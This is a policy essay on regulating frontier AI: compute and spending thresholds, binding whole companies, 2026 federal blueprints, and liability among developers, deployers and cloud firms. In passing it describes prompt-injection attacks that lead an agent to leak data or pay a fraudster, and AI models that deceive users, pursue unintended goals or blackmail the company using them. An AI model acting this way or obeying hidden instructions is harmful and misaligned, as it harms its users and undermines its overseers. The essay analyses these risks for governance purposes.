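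These safeguards work best with a high threshold. A rule covering clusters of 29,000 chips affects a few very large organisations, but a threshold of 17 chips would affect many university departments. If training keeps getting more efficient, a treaty meant to hold AI at a fixed level of ability would have to lower its limits until they covered consumer computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable even if it worked, and give this as a reason to restrict research instead. But restricting research would mean monitoring researchers, and inspectors would interview them about their work.

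The concern about state power is harder to address with technology. An authority that can switch off chips could use that power against a political opponent or a foreign rival. It would help to require several parties to agree before anyone can block a computing job, to keep the authority's legal powers narrow, and to allow appeals to a court. A treaty run by the United States and China would still give those two governments enormous influence over what everyone else may build.

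Scher and colleagues admit that their draft creates some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first, and one to ten people might control it. The strength of this argument depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is and how soon it might come. Someone who expects it within a few years may accept inspectors in every large data centre, but someone who thinks it is remote has good reason to prefer the narrower controls, since the broader ones would give governments a lasting power over computing to prevent something that may never happen.

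## The case for binding the firms that build AI

Very few companies can afford to build the most advanced AI. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten. They think the law should cover those companies as a whole, whichever models they train and chips they use, an approach they call *entity-based regulation*.

### Banks and drug makers

American drug law starts with the product. A new drug takes years to develop, by a process that changes little from year to year, and once it ships, nothing the maker does is likely to make it riskier. A failure inside a bank, however, can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Regulators therefore supervise the bank itself, and its duties depend partly on its size.

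Ball and Ramakrishnan group AI developers with banks. A widely used model constantly faces new attacks, such as jailbreaks and web pages that trick an agent into revealing private data. Its users depend on the developer to keep finding and fixing the weaknesses that these attacks exploit.

The comparison works best for a developer that keeps its weights. Published weights are more like a drug that has left the factory, because the developer can't repair copies on other people's machines. Supervising the company may improve its next model, but any check on the open model has to come before release.

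### Risks that don't belong to one model

Suppose a foreign government steals a developer's secret training method and uses it to build a powerful model of its own. A rule about how the company guards its secrets might have prevented this, but a rule about the company's models wouldn't have, because the theft doesn't change them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give two similar examples: a company that fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, and one that secretly abolishes an internal safeguard against such failures.

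Other risks come from combining models. A developer might have a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model trained on unpublished data about biological threats. Each might look acceptable when tested alone, but the agent could draw on the weaker model's knowledge. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together, each trained with little computation.

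A company's own use of its models is perhaps the most important case. A developer might use a model to trade on financial markets, build the next model or watch for intruders. If that model has goals its developer didn't intend, it could damage everything it works on. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* also favours rules for whole companies, partly because product regulation doesn't cover a model the developer never sells.

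Customers can't do much about these risks either. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tendency to deceive would probably arise during training, and that users generally have no way to detect it.

Binding the company also largely avoids the question of when a modified model counts as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the developer could report at regular intervals, instead of for each new model, on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. It would also report major decisions made between those reports. The company could then draw the lines between its models however it liked, because no duty would depend on those lines.

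They leave open how strict the duties should be. The mildest version would require only disclosure. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the strictest would resemble the constant inspection of nuclear power plants.

### The billion-dollar trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models would count, so a carmaker that spends $2 billion on self-driving software would probably not be covered. This partly addresses a concern in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that company-wide thresholds could cover huge firms in other industries that are only exploring AI.

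Ball had argued earlier, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that a company's size is a steadier measure than its computation. Companies generally want to grow, but they already want to spend less on computation, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to cut it. Ball cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently according to how much capital they hold, but accepts that this approach creates incentive problems of its own.

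A spending threshold should also need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The evidence is mixed. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed covering developers with $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Eleven months later it proposed $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and added a compute test. The spending figure stayed the same, but the revenue figure rose fivefold.

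The $1 billion figure is illustrative and quite high. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, it would buy about 7 × 10^26 operations, seven times California's threshold. A company spending just under $1 billion could put half into one very large training run and the rest into staff and experiments, and still have no duties. A lower figure would cover that company, but also more firms that are far from the frontier.

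Money is easier to understand than FLOP, but people can still argue about what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that if developers can leave out discarded versions of a model, or count only the final training process, they can hide a large part of the work from regulators. A company could also buy chips and spread their cost over several years in its accounts. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would prevent that by counting all money that a company pays or owes for AI development, however its accountants treat it. The definition includes spending on security and evaluation, so a developer near the threshold could cross it by doing more safety work.

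### Compute spending, revenue and users

A threshold could instead count only what a company spends on computation. This avoids the difficulty of dividing salaries between AI research and other work. But it favours a company that relies on a few brilliant researchers, which might build a very capable model for much less money than rivals that rely on large experiments.

Revenue is simpler still, and SB 53 uses it to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, supports revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, arguing that thresholds based on computation or training costs are unlikely to shield small companies from rules meant for large ones. A revenue test does shield them, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which each earn billions of dollars a year, would exceed any revenue threshold proposed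 so far.

But a revenue test can miss a start-up whose investors pay for a huge training run. If the start-up used the model only for its own research, it could stay below the threshold for years, while outsiders knew very little about what it was doing.

A rule based on user numbers has the same gap, since a model that only its developer uses has no outside users. It would also catch the maker of a popular app that runs on another company's model, even if that maker has never trained one. Users are hard to count as well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that developers may lack information about a model's effects after release, especially if they published the weights. User numbers are a better guide to how many people an outage or a widespread flaw could affect than to whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

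### Hybrid triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which a single model brings the whole company under the law. One version would cover any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP or spent at least $100 million on the computation for one.

A law can cover companies that meet any one of several conditions, as in that example, or only those that meet several at once. The first approach covers more companies. If a company must meet both a compute test and a spending test, the law covers fewer small firms by accident, but a developer can avoid it by failing either test.

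Ball and Ramakrishnan call hybrid triggers a sensible intermediate step towards a trigger based on the company alone. But they object that a hybrid keeps the weaknesses of whatever model property it uses, including disputes over how to count training compute.

A law that applied to developers whose models have dangerous abilities would not need to count computation, but it could discourage them from testing for those abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. Outside testers could solve this, though the law would first need some other way to decide whose models they test.

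### Who would be left out

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections at length. One is that a developer could split into several companies, each spending less than the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, cheating would be easy to notice. Their reply seems right for a well-known American company.

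The other objection is harder to answer. Dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and a law that covers only the biggest spenders would then miss much of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law would still be necessary because the leading companies would still pose risks, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

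They suggest that a second law could cover smaller firms if only a manageable number of them could build such systems. If anyone could, governments might restrict who may possess powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident about making essential infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier AI to defend it.

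Efficient developers are already a problem for these triggers. van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, argues that DeepSeek's success shows the danger of relying on compute thresholds, since future breakthroughs may come from better methods or data. The same argument applies to spending thresholds. One response is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts as frontier any general-purpose system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This would include a cheap model that performs well, but somebody has to test it first, and a developer can't know in advance whether its model will qualify.

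A state-backed laboratory abroad may have no revenue and publish no accounts, and an American regulator can't inspect its books. A country can still set conditions for foreign developers that want to sell there. OpenAI also suggests barring US agencies from using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation, which would give foreign developers a reason to accept one. But a laboratory that doesn't want American customers could ignore both rules. Controls on the chips it needs would be more likely to affect it.

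Another worry is that rules that apply to every company tend to favour incumbents, because large companies can afford compliance departments that a start-up can't. A high threshold reduces this problem by exempting small companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan say, but a start-up about to cross it would face its first large compliance bill while trying to catch up with rivals that had paid theirs years earlier. Phasing in the duties would help companies in that position.

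### The federal blueprints of 2026

Four detailed proposals for federal law appeared between June and August 2026. All four would mainly bind companies that develop AI models, but they differ on which developers to cover.

Anthropic's (2026) proposal would cover a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimates that this would cover only a few companies. The most likely are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and possibly Meta.

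Once covered, a developer would have to protect its whole development environment, including against its own staff, and hire people to try to break in. Every six months it would publish a report on the risks from all the models it offers to the public and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. This resembles the regular disclosure Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested.

ARI's August blueprint sets a higher compute threshold and a lower financial one. It would cover a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI also wants a permanent team of government examiners to inspect each developer's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

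ARI would also require developers to file confidential quarterly reports, modelled on those that listed companies file with the SEC, on how far they have automated their own research. The reports would give figures such as the share of computing power that AI systems use to work autonomously and the share of their output that a human checks. Developers would have to report any major change within four business days. These requirements would apply regardless of when a company finishes or releases a model.

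Under Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), any company that has developed a frontier model would join a new industry-funded regulator, regardless of its finances. A government agency would oversee the regulator, roughly as the SEC oversees FINRA. Google would use 10^26 FLOP as a temporary definition of a frontier model until experts can write one based on a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Industry representatives would sit on the regulator's board alongside independent directors, so a start-up might reasonably worry about rules that its larger competitors helped to write. Under ARI's plan, developers could advise, but only the government would set standards.

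OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes building on the laws of California, New York and Illinois and requiring yearly independent audits of "large frontier developers". It would also require "the most capable" models to undergo a government evaluation before public release, although the evaluators couldn't block the release. The paper defines neither phrase and sets no threshold of its own, so it is hard to tell exactly which companies OpenAI wants the law to cover.

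A more specific version is before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced in July, would cover any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers depend on spending by the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). PolicyRisk says the "large" tier requires at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue. A developer could meet the spending condition by averaging about $333 million a year over the three years, a third of what Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample requires.

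An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill has no revenue threshold for these developers, so it would cover a start-up with no income. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

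Three invented companies show how much the choice of trigger matters:

- A start-up in its first year has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has spent $600 million on AI research, including $280 million on that training run, and has $10 million in revenue.
- A mid-range developer has trained a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It spends $2 billion a year on AI research and earns $4 billion from AI.
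- A small-model developer spends and earns as much as the mid-range one, but runs many small models together. The largest took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

| Proposal | Start-up | Mid-range developer | Small-model developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| ARI | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
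| Google's initial definition | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI, if Congress copied SB 53 | Basic duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act | Lowest tier | Not covered | Not covered |

Anthropic's compute threshold is a tenth of ARI's, yet Anthropic's proposal leaves out the start-up and ARI's includes it. The compute threshold alone is therefore a poor guide to how many small companies a law would affect. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October the investor David Sacks complained that a bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, would eventually cover start-ups. Under the June proposal, at least, a start-up would also need a great deal of money or revenue to be covered.

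Ball and Ramakrishnan's pure spending trigger is the only one that covers the small-model developer, the kind of company they feared model-based triggers would miss. But it leaves out the start-up with the largest model of the three. A law could cover all three companies by applying to any company that meets either a compute test or a spending test, for example 10^26 FLOP or $1 billion a year in research spending. None of the four blueprints does this. Even that law would miss an efficient laboratory that spent $200 million a year and trained a leading model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

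Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that the House draft's distinction between developers and deployers is a loophole, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both. It argues that the law should instead cover whoever provides a model to the public. This would make it harder for a company to avoid a duty by saying it belongs to someone else. But this rule alone would not cover a developer that kept its most powerful model for itself.

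## Dividing duties among developers, deployers, compute providers and users

The furniture retailer's purchasing agent depends on a developer, a software firm, a cloud company and the retailer itself. Even a law that mainly binds the developer must leave some duties to the others, because the developer doesn't decide which passwords the agent gets or who checks its orders.

### Four ways to choose who is responsible

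The most intuitive principle is that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing project Drupal, argues for this in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es. The developer decides how to train and release a model, the product builder decides what the agent can reach and when it needs approval, and users answer for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety. Carmakers must meet safety standards, drivers need a licence, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

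Another principle is *knowledge*, which puts the duty on whoever knew about the danger or could have found out. Williams and colleagues point out that this knowledge is scattered. A firm that adapts a model may know little about how the developer made it, and the developer can't predict every adaptation.

Economists and lawyers often look for the *cheapest avoider*, the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost. The idea is associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If the law puts the cost of accidents on that party, the party has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents. *Ability to pay* also matters, since a $2 million judgment against a firm with $50,000 in the bank does little to compensate the victim.

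These principles often conflict. Suppose the model sometimes follows instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, and the agent pays a fraudster as a result. The developer probably knows most about the weakness, because it sees attacks on all its customers, and it can best afford the loss. But the software firm could have prevented the payment most cheaply, perhaps with a day's programming, by requiring a person to approve any payment to a new account. The retailer had final control, since it could have set a lower spending limit, but it may never have heard of this kind of attack.

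If the developer always paid because it was the richest party, victims would be compensated, but the software firm would have less reason to add the approval step. It would make more sense to decide first who should have taken care, then require that party to carry insurance. The choice is easier when a model has learned to deceive its users, because the developer then probably comes first on all four principles.

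### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties by role. It defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 25*). One supply chain can therefore have two providers. If a software firm builds an agent on a developer's model and sells it under its own name to a retailer, the developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the agent, and the retailer is the deployer.

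The division matters most for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it and, before selling it, complete a *conformity assessment* (a formal check against the Act's requirements). The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties match what each party controls and knows fairly closely, since only the provider can build in a way to stop the system, while making sure that somebody is watching it is something only the deployer can do.

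None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, which made compliance harder than expected. The duties will now apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into other products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The original date for standalone systems, which include those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, was 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. The Commission had proposed waiting until standards were available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), so the duties will presumably start even if the standards are late again.

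Some lighter duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, interactive AI systems have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission. This probably covers an agent that emails a supplier's sales staff. Providers and deployers once had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but under the July regulation they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

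For now, the AI Act requires more of companies that train general-purpose models than of most companies that use AI to decide who gets a job or a loan.

A company can also move from one role to another. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name on one that is already on the market
- substantially modifies one
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

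For example, if the retailer starts using its purchasing agent to rank job applicants, the retailer replaces the software firm as the provider of that system. The software firm must still give the retailer technical documentation and access for testing, and explain the agent's known limitations and failures.

But the software firm can avoid all of this by clearly stating that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. One such sentence in the terms of use could leave the retailer with a provider's duties but very little of the provider's knowledge, although the retailer would at least have been warned against making the change. The line between an ordinary change and a substantial modification is also unsettled, and CERRE reported in June that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on it.

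### Who pays after the harm

The AI Act doesn't entitle the victim of an accident to compensation. In the EU, compensation comes mainly from national law and the revised Product Liability Directive. The directive will cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. It is *no-fault*, so a victim has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

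Under the text reproduced by Lexaris, software is a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Heise online's *Software providers beware* explains that the maker of a defective software component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. So a patient injured by a faulty medical app could sue the app's maker and, if the model was the faulty component, probably the model's developer too. The patient wouldn't have to work out which of them had been careless.

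DataGuidance notes that if an update or an AI system's continued learning substantially modifies a product after the sale, the law treats the modified version as newly put on the market. The manufacturer then can't defend itself by showing that the original version was safe.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) compensates only natural persons (human beings), so a company that loses money must seek compensation under other laws. The directive leaves in place national claims based on contract or fault, but the rules for those claims differ from country to country. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have harmonised part of the law on fault claims involving AI.

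California has taken a different approach with AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, a software firm might have compared its agent to an independent contractor and argued that nobody else was at fault for the agent's unexpected decision.

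AB 316, whose prohibition the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The victim still needs a legal basis for the claim. This would often be the ordinary duty of care, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* analysis quotes from existing law. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was at fault.

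The foreseeability argument could leave a large gap in liability. A company can't argue in court that the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to act that way. For a new kind of agent, both arguments may rely on much the same evidence. The foreseeability argument should get weaker as companies publish more reports of what their agents have done wrong.

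### What cloud companies owe

The AI Act has no separate role for a company that only rents out chips, and SB 53 places no duty on one. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large models. The department doesn't appear to have finalised the rule.

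The closest thing to such a duty is the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Older export controls already restricted chip sales to companies headquartered in China. The new rule also covers chips for data centres that provide such companies with a lot of computing power, so a data centre that wants those chips has to know where its largest customers are based. But the rule only concerns particular countries, so it doesn't apply to an American start-up that rents 30,000 chips.

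A general duty for cloud companies to know their large customers would fit the principles fairly well. A cloud company can cut off a customer but usually can't see what the chips are computing. The law could therefore reasonably require it to check identities and report very large jobs, but not to prevent an agent from placing a foolish order. Cloud companies are rich enough to attract lawsuits, and if courts made them pay for harm they couldn't see, they would have a strong incentive to start reading their customers' data.

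### How a weak rule can backfire

A safety rule for one company can change how much another company spends on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025, since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) explores this with game theory. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but sets no rules for their suppliers. The suppliers might then get careless because they know someone else will check.

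The model has two companies, a developer and an application company that adapts the developer's technology. The game goes like this:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety to build in.
4. The application company decides how much to add. Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

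Call the developer's contribution to safety D, the application company's contribution A, and the developer's share of revenue s. In the simplest version of the model, the profits are:

Developer: s × (D + A) − D²

Application company: (1 − s) × (D + A) − A²

Revenue rises with total safety, since customers prefer safer products. The squared terms make each further improvement cost more than the last. If the companies split revenue equally, each maximises its profit by contributing 0.25, which gives the product a safety level of 0.50.

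Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 and makes only the application company responsible for it. The developer can contribute nothing, because it knows that the application company would rather do all the work for a tiny profit than walk away. The developer's profit goes up, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without any rule. The formulas give these results for an equal split:

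| Rule | Developer's contribution | Application company's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49, application company only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.40, application company only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.0, application company only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
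| 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With an equal revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and the reduction can be as large as a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer still earns more by contributing. In the paper's example, the companies bargain over the split after learning the rule. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue, the application company makes no profit, and safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

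Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind will backfire however the companies share revenue, as long as each gets some. They also add performance as a second quality and solve 49,686 versions of the game by computer. Rules again backfired when the minimum was just below the unregulated level.

The last row of the table shows a more hopeful result. With suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation. Each had wanted the other to invest more, but neither could trust the other's promise to do so. A strict rule for the application company alone also raises safety to 1.0, but the developer takes all the profit. The warning therefore applies to weak rules on companies that use AI, not to every such rule.

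How much this tells us about real AI companies depends on the assumptions. In the theoretical model, the regulator can measure safety as a single number and enforce the rule perfectly. There is only one developer, so the application company can't switch to a safer rival. In practice, the risk of losing customers that way might discourage a developer from cutting corners. The two companies' contributions to safety are also treated as interchangeable, but a real application company often can't make up for a developer's neglect, particularly if the AI model is deceptive. And the application company can only add safety in the theoretical model, whereas we have seen that fine-tuning can remove it.

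Laufer says the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The EU's AI Act doesn't match the bad case, in which only application companies are regulated, because it puts duties on developers of AI models and will eventually add duties for companies that build and use high-risk systems. The result is best read as a reason to ask what developers would stop doing under a proposed rule that covers only application companies.

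### How open weights separate the roles

When a developer hosts its own model, it can watch for misuse, fix weaknesses and cut off customers. It may also sell the finished agent, which makes one company the developer, deployer and compute provider. With open weights, one organisation might train the model, a site such as Hugging Face distribute it, a second firm fine-tune it, and a third build it into a product. Each has some control, but nobody controls every copy once the weights are published.

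Williams and colleagues list steps developers can take to address risky modifications, such as checking customers' identities, monitoring their activity, and limiting how much fine-tuning they can do. Many of these steps are impractical for open models, and some are impossible. Developers can still test before release how easily someone could remove the safeguards, and can warn users about dangerous modifications.

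One proposal is to start with duties on the original developer and voluntary guidance for everyone else, while governments watch for harm from modified models. If that isn't enough, a firm that knowingly makes a significant change to a regulated model's safeguards would have to register and show that the risk is still acceptable. This requirement would also stop a developer from setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent company isn't allowed to do. It would be hard to enforce against an anonymous person using a rented server.

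EU law makes some allowance for open releases, but not consistently. The EU's July regulation bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider can break this rule by selling a system without reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, while a deployer breaks it only by using a system to make them. Providers that run a system on their own platform may have to act on reports of misuse. The corrective measures expected from other providers depend partly on how they released the system.

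The rule on suppliers in Article 25 is less practical. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help it needs. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The developer of an open model might therefore need agreements with firms it has never heard of. A standard licence might be enough, but the article is unclear on this.

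### A $2 million loss

Suppose the retailer's agent books storage for timber that still belongs to a supplier. The agent misreads an email and cancels the booking, and rain ruins $2 million of timber. A software firm built the agent on a hosted model and didn't require human approval for cancellations. The supplier ignored an automatic notice of the cancellation.

In California, the supplier could sue the retailer for negligence, and for breach of contract if the retailer had promised to store the timber. The supplier could also argue that the software firm should have added an approval step. AB 316 would stop both companies from defending themselves by saying the agent acted autonomously. The developer would be harder to sue successfully, unless it knew that its model often made this kind of mistake and told nobody. The cloud company would probably owe nothing.

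If a jury assigned 50% of the fault to the retailer, 30% to the software firm, 10% to the developer and 10% to the supplier, the supplier could recover $1.8 million. For economic losses, California generally lets a victim collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, who must then try to recover the others' shares. So if the retailer and the software firm were bankrupt, the developer could have to pay the full $1.8 million despite being only 10% at fault. This follows the ability-to-pay principle and gives developers a reason to care who builds on their models.

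Contracts can then shift the loss again. Williams and colleagues note that a contract between a developer and a firm building on its model might include an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the other side's losses. A large developer can probably insist on one in its own favour. If the supplier had lost only sales and no timber had been damaged, California courts would often reject its negligence claim, leaving it to rely on its contracts.

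SB 53 would be irrelevant to the claim, since its definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage.

In the EU, the supplier, as a company, couldn't claim under the Product Liability Directive and would have to rely on its contracts or on national fault law. The AI Act would require the developer to give the software firm documentation about the model, and the software firm to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. A timber-buying agent isn't a high-risk system, so the Act's stricter duties wouldn't apply even in 2028. If a defect in the agent had instead ruined a private customer's dining table, the customer could claim under the directive without proving fault.

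Now change the model. The software firm downloads open weights, fine-tunes them, and runs them on rented servers.

| Party | Hosted model | Fine-tuned open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer | Likely defendant for carelessness or breach of contract | The same |
| Software firm | Answers for the missing approval step, and may share the loss with the developer | Also answers for its fine-tuning, and may have nobody to share the loss with |
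| Developer | Possible defendant, and owes documentation under EU law | Weaker target, and EU law may excuse it from the documentation |
| Cloud company | Probably owes nothing | Probably owes nothing |

The software firm is in a much worse position. It has "modified" the model in the sense of AB 316, and the developer can argue that the fine-tuning caused the mistake. Open licences usually disclaim liability, so the firm is unlikely to have an indemnity. But it now holds all the logs and the exact weights, which makes it easier to find out what went wrong.

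A firm that fine-tunes a model to build an agent probably wouldn't become the provider of a new model under EU law. If the original model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, the modification would have to use about 1.7 × 10^24 operations to meet the one-third test. Fine-tuning that used 1% of the original computation would need only 5 × 10^22. The firm would still be the provider of the agent.

The customer with the ruined table could still sue the software firm. A claim against the developer would depend on how the developer had released the model, since the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. heise online reports that the scope of this exemption is disputed. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services would be an obvious test case.

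### Regulating uses instead of development

A more radical way to divide the work is to leave model developers alone and regulate what people do with AI. The same model can summarise a patient's notes or write an advertisement, and only the first is likely to hurt anybody. Supporters also argue that this approach lets developers experiment without licences or technical standards. Another practical advantage is that medical and banking regulators already know their industries.

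Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating uses of AI can be far more burdensome than regulating developers. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments. These duties would have applied whenever an AI system made a decision that materially affected someone's access to things like jobs, insurance or education. At least a dozen states have proposed the same basic framework.

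The problem was that the definition of a decision included small choices made on the way to the final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, so the business might have had to assess the impact of posting it. An employer that used a chatbot to help draft the job description might have had to do the same. They worry that companies would respond by putting senior managers in charge of every use of AI, when useful new applications often come from employees trying things out.

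Their example is imperfect because, by their own account, the bill exempted small businesses, but the example works just as well for a company with 2,000 employees. The objection is also partly to bad drafting, which a bill could fix by covering only final decisions. Texas later enacted a much narrower law, HB 149, which mainly bans developing or using AI with intent to cause certain harms. But the EU's high-risk rules are also based largely on use, and lawmakers postponed them because companies were struggling to prepare, which suggests that drafting isn't the only source of the burden.

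Even a perfectly drafted use-based law would have to name the dangerous uses in advance, and nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model might do. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that policymakers need to work out which parts of the past decade's AI policy still fit general-purpose models. Use-based rules work best for harms that are easy to name, such as fake sexual images or discrimination in hiring. They are least useful when the danger comes from the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if an AI system tries to blackmail the company that uses it, it makes little sense to regulate the company, which is the victim.

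## Which limits survive copying, merging and coordination

A limit on each agent's use of a resource limits the total only if something else limits the number of agents. If a company runs 100,000 agents and lets each spend $100 a day, together they can spend $10 million a day without any agent breaking its limit. If the company starts another 100,000, the total rises to $20 million.

### Which limit binds

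We can now add a limit at each of the other attachment points, plus one on the company's payment account. For simplicity, we assume that each agent uses a million tokens a day and that one chip can run ten agents.

| Limit on | Invented ceiling | Most the agents can spend in a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each agent | $100 a day, with 100,000 agents | $10 million |
| Account | $1 million a day for each account, and the company has one | $1 million |
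| Weights | 30 billion tokens a day for all copies, enough for 30,000 agents | $3 million |
| Chips | 2,000 chips, enough for 20,000 agents | $2 million |
| Firm | $5 million a day for everything the company runs | $5 million |

The lowest ceiling binds, so the company can spend $1 million a day. Starting more agents no longer helps, because only the first row rises with the number of copies. But the company has other options:

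1. It opens nine more accounts, which raises the account ceiling to $10 million. The chips now bind, at $2 million.
2. It rents 4,000 more chips from another cloud company, enough for 60,000 agents in all. The weights now bind, at $3 million.
3. It fine-tunes the model slightly and claims a separate 30 billion tokens for the "new" one. The firm's own limit now binds, at $5 million.
4. It sets up a second company with its own $5 million limit. The chips and the weights now both bind, at $6 million.

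The company can now spend six times as much as before, although nobody has relaxed any of the limits. The first and last steps are mostly paperwork, but the chips are expensive.

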